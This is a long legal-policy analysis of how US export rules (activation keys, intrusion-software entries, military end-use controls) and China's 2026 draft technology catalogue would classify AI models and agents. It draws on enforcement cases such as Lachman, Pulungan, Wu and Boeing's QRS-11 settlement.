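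The EAR have a broader rule about access, but it fits permissions less well. Since December 2024, a software key that lets a customer use a program or machine, or renews an existing licence to use one, has needed the same level of export authorisation as the product it unlocks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) cites chip-design programs as one reason for the change. If BIS starts to require an export licence for a customer that previously needed none, the seller also needs one for later keys, even to renew access to software the customer already has.

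The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a key that starts software like the software itself, but it excludes keys that unlock dormant functions from this rule. It also warns that new features may change a product's classification. A key that starts the utility's agent would share the agent's status, but one that gives a running agent write access looks more like a key to a dormant function, so the encryption entry is the better model for write access.

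The EAR also regulate passwords, network access codes and decryption keys as "access information". Anyone who passes one on needs authorisation if they know that this will release controlled technology or software without the required approval. This rule protects the contents of a file, but the utility's credential matters because of what the agent can do with it. According to a note in eCFR, the government controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". The same reasoning would justify controlling a credential by the actions it permits.

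### The software that directs an intrusion

Entries 4A005 and 4D004 control the equipment and software used to carry out a computer intrusion, but not the intruding program itself. Such a program, called "intrusion software", is roughly one designed to evade a device's defences and then take or alter its data or make it run instructions from outside. According to the eCFR, 4D004 covers programs that someone has specially designed or modified to create intrusion software, deliver it to a target or exercise "command and control" over it, and 4A005 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified for the same purposes.

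Suppose a company sells police a product for spying on phones. An officer uses a console to create an intruding program, send it to a suspect's phone and give it commands. Entry 4D004 covers the console's software but not the program on the phone. Security researchers often need to exchange samples of intruding programs, and neither entry controls a sample by itself.

The first American attempt to adopt these controls was much wider. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the controls in December 2013, partly because of sales to repressive governments. BIS published its proposal in May 2015, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), and received 264 comments. According to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, the proposal covered products specially designed for the "operation or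 delivery of, or communication with," intrusion software, as well as for generating it.

A defensive tool may also need to communicate with intrusion software. For example, a company testing its own network may run a harmless attack and exchange messages with the attacking program. In joint comments, the digital-rights group EFF (2015) accepted that surveillance exports had contributed to human rights abuses but warned that the proposal would also affect important security research and testing tools.

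The entry now in force replaces "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control". It also excludes software limited to delivering updates, if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises the update and the updated program does not become intrusion software or a tool for directing it. Many updaters resemble an intruder's delivery system because they place new code on somebody else's machine and change how it runs. The owner's authorisation is one of the facts that distinguish the two, so permission helps determine the software's legal class.

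The correction did not exempt every legitimate tool. A console built for testing a client's defences can still fall under 4D004, because the client's consent matters only in the exclusion for updates. A licence exception lets companies that meet its conditions export such tools to most countries.

An agent rule corresponding to 4D004 would control a harness specially designed to direct agents in a listed harmful activity, but not the model or the programs the model writes. It would cover a product that sends 50 agents to search for weaknesses, build exploits and manage the computers they take over, but not a standard coding agent that writes one exploit at a user's request. A model fine-tuned to write exploits might still be covered, since 4D004 also applies to software "modified" for generating intrusion software.

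This rule identifies the software layer, often the harness, that combines separate skills into an operation. But it still relies on special design, so if a strong model can run the same operation through an ordinary harness, the rule covers neither the model nor the harness. Covering every tool that can communicate with a harmful program would close this gap, but it would also include the tools defenders use, a problem the 2015 proposal illustrates.

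### Ordinary items meant for weapons

Under the EAR's military end-use rule, 15 CFR 744.21, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a covered item is intended for a military end use or military end user in certain countries, including China and Russia. The rule applies whether or not the item is specially designed. Military end use includes incorporation into an item on the Munitions List or in the 600 series. For China, the rule covers a set of items that are otherwise lightly controlled, while for Russia it covers everything subject to the EAR.

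Suppose an American company sells industrial computers of a covered type to a Chinese manufacturer with no military business. The rule does not apply if the buyer wants them for packing machines, but the company needs a licence if the purchase order shows that the buyer will install them in rocket launchers.

Other rules also depend on both incorporation and destination. One Bureau of Industry and Security jurisdiction rule covers certain foreign-made items that a buyer will incorporate into parts for a supercomputer in China. The supplier therefore needs to know whether the item will go into a part and whether that part is for such a supercomputer.

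An agent version could require a provider to get a licence if it knows the customer intends to build the model or agent into a weapon or another critical system. This would deal with the main weakness of the design test, which is that it releases powerful general-purpose models from control. The contractor in deployment (d) could not avoid the rule by using standard weights and a standard harness, because the rule would depend on the system they are to be built into.

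The weakness of an end-use control is that it depends on what the supplier knows. A customer can misstate its purpose, and a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download may never learn who its customers are. A purpose can also change after delivery. The EAR treat a new end use within the same foreign country as a transfer, so a customer that bought an agent for payroll and then used it for targeting might need a licence itself. American officials would have trouble detecting the change and even more trouble punishing it.

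The rule also covers much more than integration. Military end use includes support for a weapon's operation, maintenance or repair, so the rule could cover an agent that orders spare parts for tanks, even if no tank depends on its output. Such a broad rule may be tolerable for exports to a few countries, but a domestic licensing law that copied it would cover much of an army's office software.

### Which precedents carry over to agents

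The utility's agent is a simple test case. When an administrator changes its credential from read-only to write, its weights, price and maker's intentions stay the same, but it can now cause a blackout.

The change would not affect the result under either the see-through rule or the *de minimis* percentages, because both assume a product with identifiable contents that somebody ships as a unit. The see-through rule can still keep a distinct weights file under control inside other products, but the percentages are of little use.

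The firearms note would work for AI agents only if drafters replaced its physical test. A manufacturer has to redesign a rifle to connect a scope to the trigger, so the integration is lasting and an inspector can see it. An agent's integration can change with a setting, so classifying agents by integration would require a record of those changes as well as an inspection.

The military end-use rule is easier to apply to AI agents because it already covers software and does not require a fixed product. It works best at the point of supply, when a provider knows where a model or agent is going. It would not cover the administrator's change unless the new credential also meant a new end use. The intrusion-software entries can apply to purpose-built harnesses, and their exclusion for updates is a useful precedent for making an owner's authorisation legally relevant.

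The activation rule fits the administrator's change best, because it treats a dormant ability, the means of enabling it and the enabled product separately. A note to 5A002 also requires product details to be available on request, so that officials can check whether the encryption works without activation. An agent law could require the same evidence about write access. But a router's encryption stays off until somebody has the right key, whereas an agent may find another route to the control system. The precedent is therefore useful only to the extent that the restriction on write access is effective.

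## China's draft list, which controls agents separately from models

A Chinese proposal lists AI agents explicitly, while American export rules apply to them only by inference. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, under the headings of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Because models and agents have separate entries, an agent could be controlled even if its model is not.

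### The draft and the duty already in force

The new entries are a draft. The ministry took comments until 15 November, and on 2 November China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described the controls as proposed. But the announcement created a registration duty that took effect on the day of publication and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force.

Before exporting any technology in the draft, a company must register the parties, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value. The Ministry of Commerce lists four situations that require this:

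1. A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
2. A company licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
3. The owner or actual controller of technology held in China becomes a foreign party.
4. The ministry tells a company that it must register.

In the third situation, a Beijing start-up with a listed planning technology must register if a foreign investor buys control of it, even if it sends no files and its engineers and servers stay in Beijing. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

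Registration is much less restrictive than licensing. As the announcement is worded, a company could still export a technology that the draft would prohibit, as long as it registered first and no existing rule forbade the export. Each company decides whether its own technology matches an entry, so precise wording already matters.

### Three ways for a model to qualify

The draft covers a large model if its training took 10²⁶ operations, it has two trillion parameters, or it ranks in the global top ten. American drafters have also used the 10²⁶ figure.

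The parameter condition adds little for a conventional model, which uses all its parameters on every token. By the usual estimate, such a model with two trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 8.3 trillion training tokens, a modest amount of text for its size. The condition matters more for a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters on each token. For example, training a model that has 2.5 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model is still covered if officials count all its parameters.

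The ranking condition can catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses. The model with 400 billion parameters in the earlier example falls well below the other two figures, but it would be covered if it ranked ninth in the world. However, a ranking compares a model with its competitors and does not measure how dangerous it is. If ten better models were released, the ninth-placed model would drop out of the top ten even though its capabilities had not changed. Developers also cannot predict a model's rank before training, although they can predict how much compute it will use.

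A separate entry would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide services, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a news report that reprints the ministry's questions and answers in full. This entry depends on the origin of the training data, a criterion that none of the American proposals uses. The criterion makes sense for protecting secrets, because small models as well as large ones can sometimes reproduce their training data.

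### What the agent entries cover

The draft would restrict four kinds of agent technology above set benchmark levels:

- planning, which breaks a goal into steps;
- multi-agent coordination, which divides work among several agents;
- tool use;
- game-theoretic decision-making, which chooses actions when the result depends on what an opponent does.

All four entries are skills. The tool-use entry depends on how well an agent chooses and operates tools in a test, regardless of which tools its eventual owner lets it use. It therefore covers a high-scoring agent that can use only a calculator, but not a low-scoring one that can open every breaker on a power grid.

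Benchmark thresholds are harder to apply to agents than to models, because an agent's score depends on both its model and its harness. Suppose the limit for planning were 80 per cent, and a company's harness scored 65 per cent with a weak model and 85 per cent with a strong one. A test with the weak model would place the harness below the limit, but if the company exported the harness alone, its foreign customer could add the strong model and exceed the limit. Testing with the strongest model available would avoid this, but it might also cover ordinary harnesses, since a strong model can make up for a simple harness.

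The draft would ban a narrower group of agents outright. According to Wallstreetcn, the ban covers agents that are "specially or mainly used for" highly sensitive settings, such as national critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government affairs, and that reach a high level of performance. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the same entry in English as covering agents that "serve" those sectors and leaves out the performance condition. Under Wallstreetcn's wording, an agent must meet both conditions, so a mediocre agent built for a power station would not be banned, even though its mistakes might be more dangerous than a good agent's.

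"Specially or mainly used for" resembles the American phrase "specially designed", but it refers to use. A developer could sell a general office agent to a thousand customers, 600 of them defence contractors. Later military sales would not change the product's status under the American test, but they might under the Chinese wording, because the agent is now mainly used in defence. If only 30 of the thousand customers were defence contractors, the ban would not apply, even if the agent did important work for all 30.

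A general-purpose agent that falls outside the ban may still need a licence under the four skill entries. The Chinese draft is better constructed on this point than the American design test, which has no equivalent second step and so exempts a standard agent from control however capable the agent is.

Two further entries concern hacking. According to the ministry's answers, the draft would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Both entries define the technology by its function, and they go further than the American controls on intrusion software, which do not cover general vulnerability research.

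### Using a model and holding a copy

According to the ministry's answers, a Chinese company needs a licence if it moves restricted technology out of China. Installing a restricted model abroad for local use does this. Giving foreign customers access to the model through an API, an app, a web page or a subscription service does not count as exporting large-model technology. American officials and companies disagree about whether hosted access can count as an export.

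Suppose a São Paulo bank wants a restricted Chinese model to summarise loan files. If the bank sends each file to servers in China, it gets back a text summary, and the developer can cut off its access at any time. If the developer installs the model in the bank's own data centre, the bank's engineers could copy the weights, retrain them or pass them on. The local installation needs a licence even though the summaries are identical.

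Developers that keep control of the copy by putting the model on their own cloud servers abroad have an intermediate option, "automatic licensing". The ministry says this will let most exports leave as soon as the company declares them. The aim is evidently to control who holds the weights, since foreigners may use the model freely in either case.

The ministry also excludes "lightweight" local deployment on devices, such as running a reduced version of a model on a phone. This exception does not fit the explanation above, because the phone's owner has a copy of some weights. The ministry may regard a reduced model as too weak to matter, but its answers give no size limit, and a reduced version of a very strong model can still be quite capable.

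The exclusion for hosted services refers only to large models, but many agents run partly in the provider's country and partly in the customer's. The model stays on the provider's servers while the harness runs on the customer's machine, next to the files and equipment it works with. If a Chinese company sells such an agent to the São Paulo bank, the model calls are outside the controls, but the installed harness may contain restricted planning or tool-use technology. The ministry's general question is whether technology has moved abroad, and in this case it has. The company could instead keep the harness in China and send only commands to the bank's systems. The bank would get the same work from the agent, probably without anyone needing a licence.

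The ministry also says the controls do not extend to products made with the listed technologies. This distinction is easy to apply to solar power, since a buyer can own a panel without learning how to make one, but an agent is both a product and a copy of the technology inside it. If every installed agent counted as a product, the agent entries would cover little beyond source code and know-how. The rule on local deployment suggests that the ministry reads the entries more broadly, but exporters would need clearer guidance before relying on either reading.

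### Open-source releases

The Ministry of Commerce states in the announcement that the draft does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. The ministry offers automatic licensing for technology that a company is about to release.

Together, these provisions have the strange result that a developer can most easily avoid scrutiny of a particular customer by releasing a restricted model or agent to everyone. A developer that installs a restricted model for one foreign bank needs an ordinary licence, and officials can examine the bank. If it publishes the same weights openly, the licence is automatic, and anyone can download them, including the bank, an army or a criminal group. Automatic licensing presumably does not extend to prohibited technology, so a company could not publish an agent built for Chinese defence systems this way.

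### The four deployments under the draft

The draft controls exports, so none of the four deployments would need a licence inside China. Suppose instead that a Chinese developer supplies all four abroad and that they all use the same model, which is in the global top ten.

| Deployment | Model stays on servers in China | Model installed at the customer's site | Would a change of permissions matter? |
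|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Chat assistant | Not controlled | Licence | No |
| (b) Coding agent on an isolated machine | Licence for the harness if its planning or tool use exceeds the benchmarks | Licence | No |
| (c) Utility agent with write access | Prohibited if high-performance and mainly for critical infrastructure; otherwise as (b) | The same ban; otherwise licence | No |
| (d) Targeting agent, advice only | Prohibited if high-performance and mainly for defence; otherwise as (b) | The same ban; otherwise licence | No |

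These results are inferences from the draft and the ministry's answers. The middle column is based on the assumptions that the harness for (b), (c) and (d) runs abroad and that the exclusion for hosted models does not exempt a harness that contains listed technology.

The draft list ranks these agents better than a pure capability test does, because the utility and targeting agents face a ban and the homework assistant does not. It covers the targeting agent, which the rule based on direct control missed because the agent only advises an officer. The sector an agent is built for is a rough proxy for its system integration, and a fairly good one when a contractor builds the agent for a single purpose.

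It is less clear whether the ban would cover an agent built for a foreign utility, because "national critical information infrastructure" could mean any country's infrastructure or only China's. If it means only China's, the ban stops foreigners from obtaining agents that Chinese utilities rely on, perhaps because those agents reveal how the grid works. An agent built for a power company in Brazil would need at most a licence. This narrower reading fits slightly better with the ministry's explanation that listed technologies could help attackers reach "sensitive systems", since that explanation is about harm to those systems, not the safety of foreign customers.

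### Permissions in China's domestic rules

The restricted agent entries depend on benchmark performance, and the ban depends on both performance and sector. None of the agent entries depends on permissions, so the Brazilian utility could change its agent's credential from read-only to write without changing the agent's class.

Within China, regulators do consider agents' permissions. In November, 极客网's *从智能体终端管控新规看* (2026) described an industry-ministry notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents. By its account, the notice covers how these agents use permissions, communicate, protect data and carry out tasks, but does not directly regulate models that companies run on internal networks. The article promotes a security company's products, so it is weak evidence for the details.

 

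Zhao Jingwu (2026) argues in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* that the law can no longer place the main duties on developers and providers simply because they have the most control. Users who grant permissions carelessly also create risks, as do third parties who plant malicious content on web pages that agents read. Chinese courts also consider more than the model. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court makes providers of software-based generative AI liable only if they are at fault, but applies a stricter standard to AI in a physical body, such as a robot.

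Export officials have a practical reason to leave permissions out. The foreign customer sets them after delivery, when Chinese inspectors cannot check them. But the exporter can measure performance and identify the intended sector before export.

### Safety or industrial advantage

The ministry says the AI entries are meant to keep the technology safe and under human control, and to encourage open-source cooperation. It warns that hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems. It also says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

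Outside observers have put more weight on rivalry. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as an attempt to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. The catalogue's history partly supports this reading. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation of the previous version, interprets the addition of battery technologies as a sign of China's confidence that it led the world in them. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times also defend the new draft partly as a way to keep core technologies from leaving the country.

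The ministry plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, which also suggests that the purpose is to protect a technical lead. Removal on those grounds makes less sense for safety, because a tool for writing malicious code can remain dangerous after a better one exists. The malicious-code entry, however, is easier to explain as a safety measure. The generous treatment of open-source releases suits neither purpose well, since publication gives away a technical lead and spreads any danger.

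## Can "designed for" be applied consistently? The enforcement cases

Under both the American design test and China's proposed ban on agents "specially or mainly used for" sensitive sectors, a company must apply the wording to its own product, usually before any official has seen it. Breaking the American rules carries a maximum penalty of a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, according to *US v. Wu* (Lynch, 2013), an appeal court opinion about electronics shipped to China.

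Because the penalties are criminal, the US Constitution requires fair notice. A court will strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. Courts are less strict about rules for businesses, which can take legal advice, and usually consider only whether the rule was clear enough for the particular defendant. Fair notice is therefore a lower standard than consistency. A defendant may have known that a sale was illegal even if two government departments would have classified the product differently.

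### A control panel with spare capacity

In 1988 the Commerce Department's control list used the phrase "specially designed" more than 100 times without defining it. Dyk (2004) had to decide in *United States of America v. Walter L. Lachman* what the phrase meant for the control panel of a hot isostatic press, a machine that squeezes material equally from all sides. It can make carbon material dense enough for ballistic missile parts. The list covered presses with a chamber at least five inches across, and also covered "specially designed" controls for them.

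According to the prosecution's evidence, Walter Lachman, Maurice Subilia and their companies agreed in 1985 to supply the Indian government with an 18-inch press and a control panel. In January 1987 they changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, which needed no licence. On the same day, Subilia signed a letter stating that the panel and other subsystems would have extra capacity for a larger vessel. The small press had two heating zones, but the panel had five heating controllers and a switch that could turn three of them off. The companies shipped the press and the panel without a licence in April 1988. Three years later, their engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland.

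The defendants argued that a panel was "specially designed" for large presses only if it had no other use. Prosecutors argued that it was enough for large presses to be among the uses its designers intended. The trial judge, Douglas Woodlock, gave the jury the prosecution's reading, and the jury convicted the defendants. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter, Woodlock then delayed sentencing for eight years and studied the history of the phrase "specially designed".

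*US v. Walter Lachman*, a later First Circuit opinion in the same case, suggests that the defendants' strongest evidence was the record of the 1975 COCOM meeting, which commenters later cited when BIS was defining the phrase. At that meeting, the American delegation had said that the phrase meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". A former Commerce official also swore that he had taught this reading at industry seminars. In 2003 Woodlock decided that his own instruction to the jury had been "fundamentally wrong". He found that Commerce had used several competing interpretations, ruled the phrase too vague for a criminal conviction and acquitted the defendants.

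The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, reversed Woodlock in 2004. Dyk found that dictionaries supported both readings and chose the broader one because it suited the purpose of the export statute. Under the narrower reading, a company could have avoided control by adding a harmless use to a dangerous product. He held that an item is specially designed for a controlled product if somebody intentionally created it for use with that product and it can in fact be used that way. A device that could work with the product only in theory does not qualify. The court treated the COCOM minutes and the officials' private views as irrelevant because the public had no access to them, and it found remarks at seminars too informal to rely on. It reinstated the convictions and told Woodlock to rule on the defendants' request for a new trial.

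The result is easier to defend than the reasoning. The letter and the switch are good evidence that the defendants knew what the panel was for. But the court also held that a company could have worked out the meaning of the phrase by ordinary legal methods, even though an experienced judge had just spent eight years on it and reached the opposite conclusion. Commerce had asked the public for help defining the phrase in 1997 and still had no definition when the court ruled.

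Commerce's 2013 definition might have changed the outcome. If small presses were still unlisted, the panel might have qualified for the mixed-use release, and the letter that helped convict the defendants could have been their best evidence.

Dyk's test gives a fairly clear answer for an agent with dormant functions. Suppose a provider sells a utility a read-only agent that already contains working code for opening breakers, with a switch to turn that code on. Like the panel's three spare controllers, the code works and was created for that use. A standard coding agent could also open breakers if someone wrote the code to connect it to them, but its makers did not create it for that purpose.

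### A rifle scope and an unpublished ruling

In 2007 Doli Pulungan, an Indonesian citizen, tried to buy 100 Leupold Mark 4 CQ/T rifle scopes and send them to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. The Munitions List covered "riflescopes manufactured to military specifications". Chicago Criminal Lawyer's *US vs Doli Pulungan* (2009), which reprints the appeal court's opinion, shows how hard it was to find out whether the Mark 4 qualified. Leupold launched the scope in 2002 and then asked the State Department, which replied in 2003 that the scope was a defense article. Some people in the trade knew of this view, but the department had not published it.

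At Pulungan's trial, a State Department official testified that the department considered the scope military. He would not say which specifications the scope met or why the department thought so, and the prosecution did not produce the ruling. The judge told the jury to accept the classification as a matter of law. The jury convicted Pulungan, and the judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison.

The Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction. A statute bars courts from reviewing the designation of defense articles "in regulations", but Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out that the department's opinion of this scope was not in a regulation. If the Munitions List had named the Mark 4, Pulungan could not have challenged the listing. Because the list only described a type of scope, the government had to prove that the Mark 4 fitted the description. Easterbrook compared keeping a designation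 in a desk drawer until a criminal trial to the tactics of totalitarian regimes.

The reversal itself rested on a narrower point, whether Pulungan knew that the scopes required a licence. The government had conceded that it must prove he did. According to Marquette University Law School's *Seventh Circuit Criminal Case of the Week*, he believed "he was violating the wrong law". His clients had told him that the United States had an arms embargo on Indonesia, but that embargo had ended in 2005.

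Prosecutors also relied on a retailer's online statement that it could not export the scope. The retailer gave no reason, and Easterbrook noted that Amazon put similar notices on memory sticks and chocolate.

The disputed phrase depended on specifications that the public might never be able to see. Easterbrook suggested that the department list in the regulation every scope it had tested and found to be covered, and keep the general description for the rest. The same remedy would work for AI models because they have names and version numbers.

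Executive Order 14409 also relies on a secret standard, because its capability threshold is classified. This does not currently raise the same constitutional problem, because the order authorises no mandatory licensing. If Congress later made it a crime to release a model above the threshold without approval, prosecutors might have to show that the developer knew its model exceeded a threshold the developer had never seen. Privately notifying the developer before release would solve this for the developer, but not for customers who had not seen the notice.

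### Microchips that two departments classified differently

Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran Chitron, a company that bought American electronic parts and shipped them to China. Two of the charges against them concerned phase shifters, microchips that bring two waves into step. The Munitions List covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for use with certain military electronics, except for items "in normal commercial use". The chips apparently also had uses in civil aviation and mobile phones, and officials took years to agree on their status:

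- In February 2002, the Commerce Department classified the chips as dual-use items on its own list.
- In August 2003, a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer orally that they belonged under the ITAR. Nobody published this advice.
- In June 2006, Chitron exported two models of the chip.
- In December 2007, the State Department ruled that one of the models was on the Munitions List.
- Before the trial, the department certified to the court that the other model was on the list too.

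Wu and Wei argued that the Munitions List entry was too vague. Lynch rejected this because it was clear which facts would settle the question: whether engineers had designed the chips for military use, whether people used them with the listed equipment, and whether they were in normal commercial use. Such facts may be hard to prove, but that does not make a rule vague. Lynch wrote that two police officers might disagree about the length of a shotgun barrel without making the law on short shotguns vague.

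The comparison is not very convincing, because the officers can agree on how to measure the barrel. There is no standard measure of "normal commercial use", and the entry did not state how many civilian sales would be enough.

Lynch took the argument about notice more seriously, since a microchip does not look like a weapon. But Chitron's suppliers had sent it documents stating that the chips were subject to State Department control under Category XI of the Munitions List. Wu had also told an employee that the key was to avoid giving suppliers information about the end user. The defendants therefore had fair notice, regardless of how an ordinary person would have understood the entry.

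The court still overturned the convictions for the phase shifters, because the trial judge had told the jury to accept two classifications that the State Department made after the exports. Officials cannot decide afterwards that a past act broke the law, so the jury had to decide whether the chips met the description in June 2006. Lynch accepted that this might complicate enforcement.

Other charges in the same trial concerned converters, which turn digital signals into analogue ones and back. The Commerce list covered those rated to work between −55 and 125 degrees Celsius. The judge gave the jury a similar instruction about the converters, but the court let those convictions stand. Anyone could compare the manufacturer's published temperature range with the list, and Wu and Wei did not dispute the figures. Of the 17 counts against Wu, 15 survived.

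The converters are the best evidence in these cases for a trigger that engineers can measure. The defendants, the trial and the type of error were the same, but the convictions that depended on a number were upheld and those that depended on design were not. Two officials with the same data sheet should classify a converter the same way, though a number can still be a poor guide to danger. Lynch described the temperature range only as more consistent with military systems than with household electronics.

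### A sensor inside an airliner

The QRS-11 is a sensor about an inch wide that measures how fast an object is turning. It was used in the guidance system of the Maverick missile and in the flight instruments of Boeing airliners. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006), the State Department determined in 1993 that the sensor had "significant military utility". The see-through rule keeps a listed part under control even inside an unlisted product, so Boeing needed the department's permission to export an airliner that contained the sensor. The department charged that Boeing exported 94 such aircraft without a licence between 2000 and 2003, including 19 to China.

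Boeing's executives pointed out that an enemy could get the part, which cost less than $2,000, more easily than by buying a $60 million jet and taking it apart. Its lawyers advised that the State Department had no jurisdiction, and Boeing kept exporting after the department told it to stop. In late 2003, two 737s left for China only because President Bush signed a last-minute waiver.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004) then changed the rule. The status of one version of the sensor now depended on what it would be installed in, such as a "standby instrument system" (the backup set of flight instruments).

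| Item exported after 9 February 2004 | Department in charge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor for any other use | State | Munitions List |
| Sensor sent abroad only to go into a civil standby instrument | Commerce | Licence for every country except Canada |
| Standby instrument that contains the sensor | Commerce | Anti-terrorism controls only |
| Civil airliner that contains the instrument | Commerce | Anti-terrorism controls only |
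| Technology for making the sensor | State | Munitions List |

The change did not excuse the earlier exports. In March 2006, Boeing agreed to pay $15 million, of a possible $43 million, and acknowledged the State Department's authority to decide what counts as a defense article. Goodrich and L-3 Communications settled related charges, which brought the total to $22 million, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. Because Boeing settled, no court decided in its case whether the sensor was still a defense article inside an airliner.

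Boeing would have struggled to claim it had no notice of the licence requirement. FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners* reported that the sensor's manufacturer stated on its website that exports required a State Department licence. A draft of the charges also alleged that Thales, which made the backup instrument, had told Boeing this, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2005).

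The rule gave less consistent results than Boeing's conduct might suggest. The 2004 exception covered the sensor only in backup instruments. A sensor used in an airliner's main instruments remained a defense article until June 2007, when the State Department's *Amendment of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2007) added the word "primary" to the exception. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007) put the change into effect in Commerce's rules and extended it to a different version of the sensor in automatic flight controls. For more than three years, a sensor's legal status had depended on whether it was in the backup or main instruments, although the risk of someone removing it was presumably much the same.

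Integration was easy to establish in this case, since an inspector can see whether a sensor is inside an instrument. But officials had written the exception for one kind of host and had to amend it when industry asked about others. An exemption for AI models built into "office scheduling software" would probably need similar amendments much more often, because developers find new uses for models faster than aircraft makers find new places for sensors.

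### Mistakes after the 2013 reform

Naming controlled parts individually, as the 2013 reform did, has not eliminated mistakes. According to Clifford Chance's *Sky High Penalty* (2024), Boeing agreed in 2024 to pay $51 million to settle 199 alleged ITAR violations, without admitting or denying them. Only some of the allegations concerned classification.

Boeing told the State Department that it had mistakenly used Commerce Department licences to export parts for the Apache helicopter's flight control system. Export Compliance Daily's *Boeing Settles US Export Control Probe With $51M Fine, Compliance Commitments* (2024) reports that these shipments ran from August 2018 to August 2022 and that the parts fall under a numbered entry of the Munitions List. Boeing had also misclassified exhaust system items, flat panel displays and aviation helmets.

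The dispute was more about which of two lists covered a part than about the meaning of a phrase. Boeing, an experienced exporter, apparently used the wrong department's licences for four years, even though a numbered entry covered the parts. Specific entries can make the law clearer, but a company with thousands of parts can still put some on the wrong list. The settlement does not establish whether the wording misled Boeing or its staff were careless.

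### Asking for a ruling first

An exporter that is unsure whether the Munitions List covers a product can ask the State Department for an official ruling, called a *commodity jurisdiction* determination. Under the ITAR, the department must give a preliminary response within ten working days of receiving a complete request. The final ruling has no fixed deadline, but an applicant can ask for faster handling after 45 days. The Commerce Department also classifies products on request, but only for its own list.

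Both Dyk and Lynch rejected claims of vagueness partly because the defendants could have used these procedures to ask for an official answer and had not. It is reasonable to expect a company to ask, as long as the answer is reliable.

An answer from the Commerce Department does not always protect a company from the State Department. Aeroflex, an electronics manufacturer, concluded that some of its microcircuits were not on the Munitions List because they met only one of the five characteristics in the entry for spacecraft parts. It asked Commerce, which apparently agreed that they were not on any list. The State Department charged the company anyway, and Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle. Export Law Blog notes that the circuits could still have been covered if someone had "specifically designed or modified" them for spacecraft, but that for several of them the State Department said only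 that customers had used them on satellites. If so, the department was treating use as proof of design. Of all these companies, Aeroflex has the best claim to have been treated unfairly, because it asked a government department first.

A ruling is also only as reliable as the facts in the request. Goodrich and L-3 paid $7 million over the QRS-11, and the allegations included omitting material facts from a commodity jurisdiction request, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS-11 Penalties*.

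Lynch cites State Department guidance that prefers that the manufacturer request a ruling, because it has the design and sales records, and suggests that other applicants need a letter of authorisation from it. A utility that wanted a ruling on its agent might therefore need help from the model's provider. The department also does not publish its rulings as regulations, so a second utility with the same agent might never learn of the first utility's ruling.

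Courts disagree about whether anyone can challenge a State Department ruling that an item is a defense article. In the leading software case, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the department about a diskette of encryption source code. The department ruled that the diskette was a defense article, although a printed book containing the same code was not. In 1996 a federal trial court held that the statute barred it from reviewing the ruling on the diskette. Judge Easterbrook later took the view in Pulungan's case that courts can review such rulings, and Judge Lynch left the question open.

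Karn's case also shows that the content of software may count for little in its classification. Anyone could have typed the book's code into a computer and produced the same program. A test based on what the code did, or on what Karn had designed it for, would have treated the book and the diskette alike. AI models raise a similar problem, because a provider can supply the same weights as a download, on a disk or inside a finished agent.

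### How representative the disputes are

Defenders of the design test can reply that these are a few disputes among very many routine classifications. Most products are obviously civilian or military, and companies can resolve many doubtful cases by asking for a ruling. The State Department's rewriting of the Munitions List category for night vision, lasers and guidance equipment gives this reply some support. According to the Federal Register (2016), 120 parties commented on the first draft and 38 on the second, and most comments stated that the proposed controls drew a clear line between exclusively military items and those with civilian uses. People who have to use a list are good judges of its clarity, but they were commenting on the new entries, not on how officials would apply them.

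The facts also support the defenders. Subilia wrote a letter about spare capacity, Wu told staff to withhold information, and Boeing kept exporting after an order to stop. None of them had tried hard to follow the rules and then broken them by misreading an obscure phrase. Pulungan, who had the strongest complaint about a secret classification, won his appeal. The wilfulness requirement for criminal liability also protects people who make honest mistakes, although it does not prevent a civil settlement like Boeing's in 2024.

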